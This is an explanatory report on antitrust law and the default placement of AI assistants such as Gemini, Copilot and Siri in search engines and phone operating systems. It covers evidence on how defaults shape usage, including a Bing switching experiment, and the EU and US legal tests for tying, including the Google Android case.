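# Antitrust and the default placement of AI features in search engines and operating systems

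## What does it mean to make an AI feature the default?

An AI assistant is a program, such as Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Apple's Siri, that answers questions and carries out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. People can seek one out, as hundreds of millions did with ChatGPT. Google, Microsoft and Apple can also put an assistant, or answers written by AI, inside the search engines and the phone and computer software they own, which billions of people already use.

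Strictly, a default is the product a device or program uses unless the user changes the setting. In debates about AI, the word often also covers any arrangement that puts one company's AI feature in front of people before they have chosen it. Antitrust law is relevant because the company making the arrangement may have so much power over the underlying product that rivals cannot counter the arrangement. Whether a particular placement breaks the law depends a good deal on the details, starting with the kind of placement.

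### Five kinds of placement

Pre-installation means putting an app on a device before anyone buys it. Samsung, for example, sells its recent Galaxy phones with the Gemini app already on them. Owners can ignore Gemini and download ChatGPT, so pre-installation alone doesn't lock anyone in. But Google doesn't have to persuade them to download its app, as every rival does.

A default setting determines what a device does if the user makes no choice. For example, Safari, the browser on Apple's iPhones, sends searches to Google unless the user chooses another search engine. That setting is much older than generative AI, but it now also brings users to AI-written answers, which often come first on Google's results page.

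A default can also determine invocation, the way a user calls up an assistant, such as with a spoken phrase or a long press on a button. On an iPhone sold in the United States, holding down the side button opens Siri. If ChatGPT is also installed, opening it may take a few more taps. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in January 2026, describes the issue as "who answers first", since the button selects a service before the user has compared anything. Control of the device also affects how good a rival assistant can be. The Bruegel think tank's working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) lists what an assistant needs to work properly on an Android phone: the means of invocation, data about what the user is doing, the ability to act inside the device, and access to the system's own AI models.

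A company can also build the AI into a product people already use. The largest example is AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above or among its ordinary search results. A person who searches gets the answer without installing an app or pressing an extra button.

Finally, a company can add an assistant to a paid subscription. Microsoft has done this with Copilot in its consumer plans for Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel. Unlike users of a free search page, these subscribers pay for the assistant whether or not they use it, and a rival that charges for its own must persuade them to pay for a second one.

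These kinds overlap in practice. Gemini on a new Galaxy phone is both a pre-installed app and the assistant that opens when the user long-presses the side button. Regulators also use the labels loosely. In July 2025, the Italian competition authority opened a case over Meta AI, an assistant that Meta had placed in WhatsApp's search bar. The authority called this pre-installation, although Meta AI is a feature inside WhatsApp and users could not remove it.

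### Who holds the gateways

Google had 90.42% of worldwide search from January to September 2026, against 4.85% for Microsoft's Bing, according to *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), a compilation of data from the web-analytics firm StatCounter. Google's yearly average has stayed between 89% and 93% since 2010. Its lead is smaller in the United States, where Search Engine Journal reports 84.13% for Google and 10.52% for Bing. These figures compare search engines only with one another and leave out questions that people put to ChatGPT instead of Google, so they are better evidence about search than about the wider business of answering questions.

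Phones run on either Google's Android or Apple's iOS, and the balance between them varies by country. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025) put Apple at 50–60% of UK phones and tablets and Google at 40–50%. Android is well ahead worldwide, with 43.32% of use across phones, tablets and computers compared with 14.55% for iOS, according to StatCounter data in *Operating system/Windows share (End of September 2025)* (2025).

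The two companies also distribute their software differently, which matters legally. Apple makes every iPhone and decides alone what goes on it. Google licenses Android and its app store to Samsung and other manufacturers, so contracts govern much of its placement, and a court can examine their terms.

On desktop computers, the gateway is Microsoft's Windows, which had 56.55% of worldwide use in June 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share*. That figure probably understates Microsoft's position. StatCounter counts page views rather than machines, and it could identify the operating system for only about 78.5% of page views. Windows had roughly 72% of those.

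Two of the three companies, Google and Apple, are business partners as well as rivals. Google pays Apple a share of the advertising revenue from searches that Apple's devices send to Google, and the CMA found that this agreement dampens competition between them. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Apple would build its next AI models on Gemini.

### Market power and the ways to misuse it

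American law speaks of monopoly power and EU law of dominance. The tests differ in detail, but both terms refer to lasting power to act largely free of competitive pressure. A high market share is evidence of such power but not proof, since a company with 90% of a market that newcomers could easily enter would still face competitive pressure. A company can also have such power with a much lower share. Apple has little more than half of UK devices, and the CMA still concluded that it has "substantial and entrenched market power", the phrase in the British statute. Few people switch between iPhone and Android, app developers must go through Apple to reach iPhone owners, Apple prohibits alternative app stores and browser engines, and it has made high profits for at least ten years. The CMA considered whether AI might change this and saw no development likely to eliminate Apple's power within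 five years.

Competition authorities look for a harm called foreclosure, in which a company shuts rivals out of the customers, distribution or inputs they need to compete. Losing customers to a better product is not foreclosure. Three kinds of conduct come up repeatedly as possible causes, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a company called Alder makes the operating system on most phones and licenses it to phone makers. Alder also makes an AI assistant. A smaller company, Birch, makes only an AI assistant.

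**Tying.** Alder lets phone makers have the operating system only if they also install its assistant. They cannot do without the operating system, so they take both. They remain free to add Birch's assistant, but a maker may see little point in shipping two programs that do the same job. (Bundling is the looser term. It covers any supply of two products together, including cases where the buyer can refuse one.)

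**Exclusive dealing.** Alder drops that condition and offers phone makers a share of revenue if they agree not to carry or promote Birch's assistant. Makers can refuse, but then they don't get the money. A contract that never uses the word "exclusive" can have the same effect if a maker would lose the payment by giving Birch's assistant any real prominence.

**Self-preferencing.** Alder lets its own assistant wake to a spoken phrase, read the screen and send messages, but withholds those functions from Birch's. It asks nothing of the phone makers this time. People can still install Birch's assistant, but Alder's restrictions make it work worse on the phone than it otherwise could.

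The remedies differ accordingly. A court can order Alder to license the operating system without the assistant, or strike out the clause against Birch. Self-preferencing is harder to undo, because someone has to decide which functions Alder must open, to whom, and with what protection for users' data. Engineers call it interoperability when a rival's product can use the same device functions as Alder's own.

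### Antitrust and rules set in advance

Being dominant is not itself unlawful. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising a market, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abusing a dominant position. Both require improper conduct as well as market power. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power from growth due to a superior product, business skill or historical accident.

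An antitrust authority has to work case by case. It defines the market, proves that the company has power in that market, and shows that particular conduct harmed competition or, in the EU, was capable of doing so. The company can reply that the conduct had a legitimate benefit. The process is slow. The European Commission decided its case over Google's pre-installation terms for Android in July 2018, and the first appeal court ruled in September 2022.

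Some legislatures have therefore written rules that apply in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and users. The Commission has to show only that a gatekeeper broke a rule, not that it caused harm. One duty, in Article 6(7), concerns interoperability, and in April 2026 the Commission issued a draft of what Google must do on Android to comply. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* welcomes the draft as a way to avoid "a long and ineffective antitrust case".

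The drawback is that legislators must guess which products will matter, and they drafted the DMA without today's AI assistants in mind. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre generally sceptical of intervention, points out in its white paper *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* that the DMA automatically covers an AI feature inside a designated service, while a standalone assistant may escape it, however large it grows, unless regulators stretch an existing category to cover it.

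Britain's regime, in force since January 2025, falls somewhere between the two models. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it finds substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It must finish each investigation within nine months. Designation is "not a finding of wrongdoing", as the CMA said of Google, and imposes no immediate duties, but it allows the CMA to set requirements for the company after further consultation. The mobile platform designations last five years.

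| Company | Activity | Status in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Google | General search and search advertising | Designated October 2025 |
| Apple | Mobile platform | Designated October 2025 |
| Google | Mobile platform | Designated October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Business software, including Windows | Proposed October 2026 |

The final decision on Microsoft is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). A June 2026 decision already requires Google to let news publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews, according to the British Copyright Council.

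The status attaches to an activity rather than a whole company, so where Google puts its AI affects which rules apply. The search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, but not the Gemini assistant. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, reports that the CMA excluded Gemini because the proportion of people using it much as they would use general search was still "very low". The CMA has kept that exclusion under review.

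The United States has no general equivalent of the DMA. Srinivasan proposes achieving part of what it does through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2022 the commission interpreted that section as covering some harmful practices at an early stage, without the full inquiry that an antitrust case requires. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could still ship a phone with a default assistant, but the owner could quickly reassign the button to another assistant.

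### Product improvement or extension of power

Two views of integration underlie the legal argument. ICLE sees integration mostly as product improvement. It argues that an assistant inside the program where someone is already working saves effort, that nearly every company in the business distributes AI through its own services, and that a large platform that does so may be ChatGPT's strongest competitor. It cites Meta AI, whose share of the chatbot market was below 1% in January 2026 despite its place in WhatsApp. However, market-share figures drawn from web traffic may well miss use inside WhatsApp. On ICLE's view, an authority should not presume harm from integration alone.

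The other view is that integration lets a company that won search or phones extend its power into assistants, with a head start it did not earn in that market. DMG Media, publisher of the Daily Mail, told the CMA that Google plans to use Gemini to "leverage its dominance of search into dominance of AI". Bruegel's paper argues more generally that an AI service should succeed on its merits, not because its maker already owns a distribution channel. Microsoft rejects this description of its own conduct. "All our products including Copilot are open and interoperable," a spokesperson said in The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (2026), adding that customers can use them alongside competing services. The CMA is now examining whether customers can choose freely, and its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* consultation lists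 default settings among the practices that might make switching harder.

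## How strongly do defaults shape what people use?

Both views of integration depend partly on how many people keep a default they would not have chosen. Google usually replies that competition is "only a click away". Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, finds this hard to reconcile with the company's spending. Google pays tens of billions of dollars a year for default status in search, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2021, and would be unlikely to do so if the setting had no effect. But even a modest effect can be worth billions in a market this large, and the payments don't show why people keep the default, which the right remedy, if one is needed, depends on.

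### Three reasons for staying

Status quo bias is people's tendency to keep what is already in place, even when changing it is easy. It has at least three possible causes.

Switching costs are the time and trouble of changing products, such as finding the right menu, learning a new product, and moving data. Someone who slightly prefers a rival may decide that switching isn't worth the effort. Researchers can measure this by removing the effort. They guide people through the settings, let them choose freely, and count how many switch.

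Inattention means that a person doesn't think about switching, even though they might prefer the rival and could switch in seconds. To measure this, researchers can move one group to a different product and leave them alone, then ask a similar group that has used the product to choose between it and the original. If a larger share of the first group ends up with the new product, the difference consists largely of people who would have switched back had they thought about it.

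People with wrong beliefs about a rival do consider it, but reject it only because they think it is worse than it is. A default can cause these beliefs indirectly, since people who never leave it never try anything else. Researchers can test for this by comparing people's choices before and after they have used the rival.

None of this applies to people who know both products and simply like the default better.

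### The Bing experiment

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to make these comparisons. In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop and laptop users through Prolific, a panel of paid survey takers. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who had consistent habits and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches.

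Everyone could earn $25 for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Group | Share of Google users | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4% | Showed them how to change their bookmarks |
| Active Choice | 10% | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it |
| Default Change | 10% | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone |
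| Switch Bonus | 76% | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose |

When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. That is about two of the 149 Google users in the Active Choice group, so the true rate could be a few times higher, though still low. Among the much smaller number of Bing users, 14% moved to Google. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, and some of these people had apparently been using Bing only for that reason.

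Far more people switched when they were paid to use Bing. Bing's share of searches over the two weeks was 31% when the offer was $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many Google users therefore care little which search engine they use, but a sizeable minority would not give up Google for two weeks even for $25.

After the payments stopped, the researchers asked people who had switched to Bing for the money to choose again, and 33% kept it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.2%, because people who accept a few dollars to leave Google are probably less attached to it. It is fairer to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who turned the offer down. Both groups made a free choice, but the Switch Bonus group had first been offered money to try Bing. At the end of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in that group and 2.5% in the Active Choice group.

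In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of those who had stayed by choice said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Their ratings of Bing's overall quality had also risen, closing about a third of the gap with Google. The first answer suggests that experience corrected a wrong belief, while the second could describe a habit that two weeks with almost any competent search engine would have created. Allcott and colleagues accept both readings and calculate that market shares would be much the same under either.

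In the Default Change group, 81% took the $10. Of those who switched, 66% were still on Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months, though they had been asked to stay for only two days. When asked why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep Bing.

The comparison with the Switch Bonus group shows the effect of inattention. After four weeks, Bing had 40% of searches among people whose default had changed, against 22% among those who had received an offer to use Bing for much longer but had then faced a choice. The experiment may understate the effect in ordinary life, because these participants had changed the setting themselves, with instructions, and knew where to find it, while many owners of a new laptop have never seen it.

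### What keeps people on Google

Allcott and colleagues use a model to work out how much each cause contributes. In simplified notation, the share of a browser's users who end up on the search engine that is not its default is:

**share = (1 − φ) × S(Q − C)**

Here φ (phi) is the fraction of people who never pay attention and so never leave. Q is how much better people believe the alternative is, and it is negative if they think the alternative is worse. C is the cost of switching, spread over time. S converts the result into a share of the attentive users, allowing for differences in taste.

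An estimated 34% of users (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%) do not reconsider which search engine they use. The others do, and fairly often. Estimated switching costs are less than one cent per two weeks. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent drop is enough to move a good number of users to Bing, because so many are close to indifferent between Google and Bing.

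The model predicts that 18% of Chrome users would choose Bing if they all paid attention and knew it from experience. If 34% never paid attention, that share would fall to about 12% (18% × 0.66). Bing's actual share on Chrome in the model is 1.3%, so most of the shortfall comes from people who consider Bing and underrate it.

In the model, removing all three frictions (switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs) would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%. Google would keep about three-quarters of the market because people prefer it. Correcting beliefs alone would raise Bing's share by about nine percentage points. Removing only switching costs and inattention would not raise it, because slightly more Edge users would move to Google than Chrome users would move to Bing. A screen that only asks people to choose a search engine would therefore do little for Bing.

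Frictions account for roughly 13 percentage points of Google's share of desktop search. Defaults may not explain all of that, since people may also underrate Bing because of its reputation. But people can judge a search engine properly only by using it, which makes it what economists call an experience good, and people who never question the default have few occasions to try another.

### Does more data keep Google ahead?

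Defaults might also have a slower effect, because search engines learn from what their users type and click. A search engine that loses users to a default may get worse and then lose more. In a theoretical model of this loop, Hovenkamp shows that even a small switching cost can greatly change market shares if learning is strong enough. In most plausible cases within the model, consumers are worse off when a dominant search engine holds the default almost everywhere, but they can benefit when a smaller rival holds it on a single browser, because this forces the leader to compete harder.

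Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records to study how much Bing's results improve as it collects more data. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing for a year each, tracking how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. The click-through rate rose, but with diminishing returns. They estimate that access to Google's data on searches and clicks would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

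Users might not respond much even to a larger improvement. For part of the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. These users noticed the lower quality and clicked the top result much less, but Bing's share afterwards fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points. Combining the two estimates, Allcott and colleagues predict that sharing Google's data would leave market shares almost unchanged.

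The paper itself describes this part as more speculative than the experiment. It assumes that extra data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. It also extends a pattern found in new search terms to popular ones, which receive far more searches. The main estimate leaves out anything Bing learns from one query that helps with another, but a version that includes such learning gives similar results.

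The figure of 1.3 points does not apply to much smaller search engines, or to the conversations that companies use to improve AI assistants. On the estimated curve, each doubling of data adds roughly the same amount to the click-through rate. Bing already has a great deal of data, so adding Google's would multiply it only a few times over. A much smaller search engine could double its data many more times.

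### How far the search results reach

The experiment covered only desktop computers, because parts of it could not be run on phones. Switching may well be harder on a phone, or in a search bar built into Windows, Android or iOS. The participants were also younger, better educated and better paid than US adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually responsive to a $10 offer.

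The researchers have ties to both Microsoft and Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing records. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The researchers wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Microsoft had no right to review the paper. They also filed their analysis plan before collecting any data, which limits their ability to pick convenient results.

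*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that would fill part of the gap. It uses Apple's Shortcuts tool to change the default search engine on participants' iPhones, and collects Safari histories to see what they do next. One group is switched to DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that promotes itself on privacy. The paper gives the design but no results.

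### Does placement work for AI assistants?

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment that randomly assigns people a default AI assistant. The available surveys and usage data can't separate the effect of placement from people's preferences.

In the most detailed survey, Jennifer Zou of the software company Profound questioned 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, also through Prolific (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). She counted an assistant as someone's main one if they used it for most of their types of tasks.

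| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% |

Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its office programs, yet only about one in nine Copilot users relies on it more than any other assistant. The figure is about one in five for Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, doesn't own a major search engine or operating system. This is consistent with placement getting people to try an assistant but not making them prefer it. However, the survey can't show how many people would use Copilot without this placement, and the number might be far lower. Gemini is harder to interpret, because either Google's distribution or the product's quality could explain why its reach almost matches ChatGPT's.

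In YouGov surveys of recent AI users in the United States, the share naming Gemini as their preferred tool also rose, by 6.8 percentage points between February and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell by 5.9, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead*. ChatGPT still led by 33.7% to 18.2%. In *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, EMARKETER expects further gains for Gemini, largely because of Google's "massive reach". That is an analyst's judgement, and improvements to Gemini itself could produce the same trend.

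Figures from phones are also hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that among people who had used an assistant built into their phone, 40% had used ChatGPT, 40% Gemini and 37% the older Google Assistant. PYMNTS, a trade publication, attributes this pattern to distribution rather than preference. But people get ChatGPT on their phones largely by downloading an app, so its tie for first place doesn't fit that explanation well.

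After a public consultation that drew around 40 contributions, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, concluded in *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) that pre-installation gives an AI assistant a significant initial advantage in visibility and adoption. It also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic became major players without controlling the whole supply chain. OpenAI benefited from being first, and Anthropic sold through partners that already had business customers. Newcomers can't be first, so OpenAI's success is weak evidence that distribution no longer matters. The opinion does not estimate the size of the advantage, and many contributors to the consultation had a commercial interest in the outcome.

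Some experimental evidence suggests that exposure changes later choices. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports three laboratory studies and a month-long field study, run with OpenAI, on people seeking emotional support. Participants assigned to an AI became more inclined to choose AI later, even if they had first wanted a human. This resembles what happened with Bing. But participants were choosing between AI and people, so the studies don't show that exposure to Gemini would draw someone away from ChatGPT.

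### Using several assistants at once

People seem to have more experience with rival AI assistants than with rival search engines, and this difference could matter a great deal. Google users in the Bing experiment made about 98% of their searches on Google, so most had little recent experience with other search engines. By contrast, four in five of the people Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant. If unfamiliarity with rivals is the main friction protecting Google in search, it should protect a default assistant less.

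The influence of defaults may not disappear with AI assistants. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. People may learn to trust an assistant by using it, as Google users learned to think better of Bing, or they may use the assistants they already trust. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so the data can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

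Trying a second assistant also doesn't mean relying on it. Only about 43% of Zou's respondents had different main assistants for different tasks, and the figure was lowest, at 38%, among people whose main assistant was Gemini. Usage is even more concentrated when measured by time. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*.

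Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, are more optimistic and conclude that switching costs are negligible. In their survey from late 2025, 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. This evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they recruited mainly from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, and most respondents used AI daily. More importantly, adding a second assistant is easy even when leaving the first would be hard.

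### What could make an assistant harder to leave

Switching costs turned out to be tiny for desktop search, where changing the default takes a minute and there is little to move. But after months of use, an assistant that remembers its user may know their job, family, writing style and unfinished projects, while a new one has none of this information. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that stored histories make assistants more personal but also make switching between them difficult. It wants users to be able to take their data with them without losing much information or functionality.

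Moving memories between AI services may be technically awkward. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each keep memories within their own service and share no common format. It also cites research in which passing memories directly between agents running on different models made those agents perform worse. An export button might therefore transfer the facts but not all of their usefulness.

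There is also a theoretical argument against making memory too easy to move. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) models memory as something the user and the company must both keep up to date. In the model, portability gives people more access to their memories now but reduces the stock of useful memory in the long run.

Personal data and links to other apps could also keep people from switching assistants. An assistant that can read a user's email, calendar and documents is more useful than one that can't, and Google and Microsoft already store this material for many people. One contributor told the French authority that an assistant's value to a business depends fundamentally on the company data it can reach. If a rival can't get the same access, a user who switches loses functions as well as history, and exporting the assistant's memory won't restore those functions.

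All of this is plausible, but it hasn't been measured. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that accumulated memory raises switching costs and concentrates markets, and that strong portability rights weaken both effects, but it leaves these claims for others to test. A proper test would give some users a working way to transfer their history and app connections, withhold it from others, and count how many in each group leave.

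## When is bundling an assistant with another product illegal tying?

A company can legally bundle an AI assistant with a phone, an app store or a messaging service. It risks a finding of illegal tying if it has market power over the product customers want, gives them no way to get that product without the assistant, and weakens competition among assistants as a result. American and European courts broadly agree on these elements but disagree about how much harm an authority must prove and who must prove that the bundle has benefits. Either issue could easily decide a case about an assistant.

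### The American test

American courts usually start tying cases from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans used one firm of anaesthetists for every operation, and Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist from outside the firm, sued after the hospital turned him away. The hospital's operating rooms were the tying product, which patients came for, and the firm's services were the tied product, which patients had to take as well.

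The hospital replied that it sold a single package of surgical care, but the Court looked at demand. Under its test, two items are separate products if enough customers want to buy the tied item on its own that selling it separately is efficient, even if one item is useless without the other. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, so anaesthesia and surgery were separate products, although hardly anyone wants an anaesthetic without an operation.

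The seller must also have market power over the tying product. If one of a dozen food shops refused to sell flour without sugar, shoppers could buy flour at the other eleven. A patent, a high market share or a unique product may give a seller that power. Hyde's case failed largely on this point, because about 70% of patients in the parish went to other hospitals.

A seller coerces, or "forces", buyers when it uses its market power over one product to make them take another that they "either did not want at all, or might have preferred to purchase elsewhere". There is no tie if buyers can take either product alone, even if the seller also offers the two as a package.

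Finally, the tie must affect a substantial volume of commerce in the tied product. The Court added that rivals lose no sale if the buyer would never have bought the tied product from anyone. This qualification matters for free software. For example, OpenAI loses no customer when a phone owner who has no interest in AI ignores Gemini.

When all these elements are present, American courts can condemn a tie "per se", without studying its effect on the market. Otherwise the plaintiff must show that the tie unreasonably restrained competition. Courts decide this under the "rule of reason", by weighing the tie's harms against its benefits. Hyde also lost under this test, because he had no evidence that the price or quality of either service had suffered.

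### Why software got a different rule

In the late 1990s, Microsoft required computer makers that licensed Windows 95 or 98 to license its Internet Explorer browser too, at a single price, and barred them from removing it from the desktop. Users could not uninstall the browser with Windows 98's usual tool for removing programs, and Windows 98 sometimes opened it even when they had chosen another default. The trial court held that these practices were a per se illegal tie.

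In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington set that finding aside and sent the tying claim back for trial under the rule of reason, because it had several concerns about condemning such ties automatically.

One objection to the demand test was that it relies on how people bought the products before they were combined. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have seemed to be tying two products, because drivers were still buying starter motors separately. A court applying the test then might have punished an improvement that drivers now take for granted.

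The court also noted that nearly all operating system companies bundled a browser, including those without market power. Such companies can't force anything on their customers, so they probably bundled because it saved costs or customers liked it. Bundling could also help software developers, who could rely on every Windows computer having the same browser code instead of supplying their own.

Judges had little experience with tying claims about integrated products. The Supreme Court's earlier tying cases concerned such things as railway land and salt for industrial machines, and in none of them had the seller built the tied product into the tying one.

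In the same judgment, the court still held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by stopping computer makers from removing Internet Explorer. It also observed that a good reason for including some browser code in Windows might not justify including a whole browser, and was a much weaker reason for preventing the browser's removal.

No court did the weighing, because the Justice Department dropped the tying claim, so the judgment gives a method for assessing software ties but no example of the result. It is also limited to software platforms whose owner adds a complementary function, which describes an assistant on a phone fairly well. Courts in other parts of the United States don't have to follow the judgment.

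### The European test

The EU's test comes from another Microsoft case. In 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally tied Windows Media Player, a program for playing music and video, to Windows. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld that finding in 2007. It accepted a test with five conditions:

- The tying and tied products are separate.
- The company is dominant in the market for the tying product.
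- Customers cannot get the tying product without the tied one.
- The practice forecloses competition.
- The company has no objective justification for it.

The conditions on separate products, power and coercion are close to those in *Jefferson Parish*. On foreclosure, the Commission examined how the tie was affecting the market rather than presuming harm, since people could download other media players. Microsoft objected that customers paid nothing extra for the player and didn't have to use it, but the General Court held that there could still be coercion. This matters for AI assistants, which often come free and are easy to ignore.

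### Google's terms for Android phones

The Commission then applied this test to Google. Anyone may copy and modify Android's basic code, but it does not include Google's own apps. A phone maker needs a licence from Google to include the Play Store, Google's app store. Few makers could sell an Android phone in Europe without the store, and Google used the licence and its advertising revenue to set several conditions.

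| Agreement | What Google required | Result in the EU courts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution agreement | Makers that wanted the Play Store had to pre-install Google Search | Illegal tying from 2011 |
| Distribution agreement | Makers that wanted the Play Store and Google Search had to pre-install the Chrome browser | Illegal tying from August 2012 |
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | Makers that wanted Google's apps could not sell any device running an unapproved version of Android | Illegal from 2011 |
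| Revenue share agreement | To get a cut of Google's advertising revenue, makers and mobile networks could not pre-install a rival search service on any device in an agreed range | General Court annulled the finding of illegality |

The anti-fragmentation agreements also covered devices that carried none of Google's apps. Amazon, for instance, had built its own operating system, Fire OS, from Android's code, but six of the largest phone makers refused to make devices for it and told Amazon that doing so would breach their agreements with Google.

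FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the Commission in March 2013. In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion and gave it 90 days to end the practices. In September 2022, the General Court upheld most of the Commission's decision but rejected the finding against the revenue share agreements, because the Commission had overstated how much of the market they covered and had made four errors in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the payments. The court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

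Google appealed again and lost on every ground, according to *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the final ruling. The ruling came on 2 July 2026, more than thirteen years after the complaint. Some companies that the Commission's decision might have been expected to help supported Google in court, including the phone makers HMD and Gigaset, and Opera, whose browser competes with Chrome.

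### Status quo bias and the quality of Google's apps

Google pointed out that its distribution agreements did not stop anyone from installing a rival search app next to its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) accepts this, but notes that revenue share agreements barred makers from adding a rival search service to more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016. The judges allowed the Commission to consider this as part of the context even though it had not proved the revenue share agreements illegal. Opera found it odd that EU law should condemn pre-installation that left room for rivals but not the payments that shut them out.

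Google also said that users could download a rival app in seconds. Few users did, which the Commission blamed on status quo bias. Google said that people preferred its apps, and that the Commission had to rule out this explanation before blaming pre-installation.

The Court of Justice disagreed because the Commission had shown by other means that pre-installation distorted users' choices. Phone makers had testified that prominent placement and default settings increase an app's use, and Google accepted that people are more likely to use a pre-installed app. Once the Commission had proved this bias, it could not be assumed that users chose Google for its quality. Google had to prove both that its apps were better and that their quality explained the lack of downloads, and it did not. The Commission had noted that Google's apps had no obvious advantage in users' Play Store ratings.

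Google warned of an absurd result in which pre-installing a poor app would be legal, because users would replace it, but pre-installing a good one would be illegal, because they would keep it. The judges called this a misreading, since the Commission had separate evidence of a bias that the low number of downloads only confirmed. That answers the legal point, but Google's concern is partly justified in practice, because a company with an excellent pre-installed app may struggle to prove how many people would have chosen it anyway.

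Both sides could have been partly right. Allcott and colleagues found that frictions explain some of Google's share of American desktop search, but preference explains most of it. The EU courts ruled that pre-installation gave Google an advantage that rivals could not offset. They did not decide how much of Google's share came from that advantage, because they did not need to.

### Two tests the Commission could skip

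Google argued that the Commission should have compared the real market with a "counterfactual", a realistic picture of the market without the disputed terms. Google gave phone makers Android and the Play Store for free, and in return they installed the apps that earn Google its money. Google suggested that without this exchange there might have been no free Android, and fewer opportunities for everyone, including rival search engines.

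The Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that the conduct caused the harm, but may do so with a counterfactual or other evidence. The Commission has to prove only that the conduct was capable of excluding rivals, so it need not measure how many it excluded. At a later stage of the analysis, Google had to prove that any benefits of the free licence justified its terms. The General Court had found that Google failed to prove this, and Google did not challenge that finding in its final appeal.

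The other dispute concerned the "as-efficient competitor" test. Under this test, an authority considers whether a hypothetical rival that is equally efficient but not dominant could have matched the dominant company's conduct. The test works best for prices and payments. If Google pays a phone maker for exclusivity, an economist can calculate whether an equally efficient search company could afford to pay as much. Google wanted the Commission to apply the same test to pre-installation.

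The judges gave two reasons for not requiring the test. First, tying is in principle not a normal way of competing, so an authority does not need the test to show that a tie departs from competition on the merits. Second, the test may make no sense in a market with high barriers to entry and strong network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The conduct itself may prevent an equally efficient rival from ever emerging in such a market. In practice, too, a search company without an indispensable app store can't respond to Google's tie with a tie of its own, however efficient it is.

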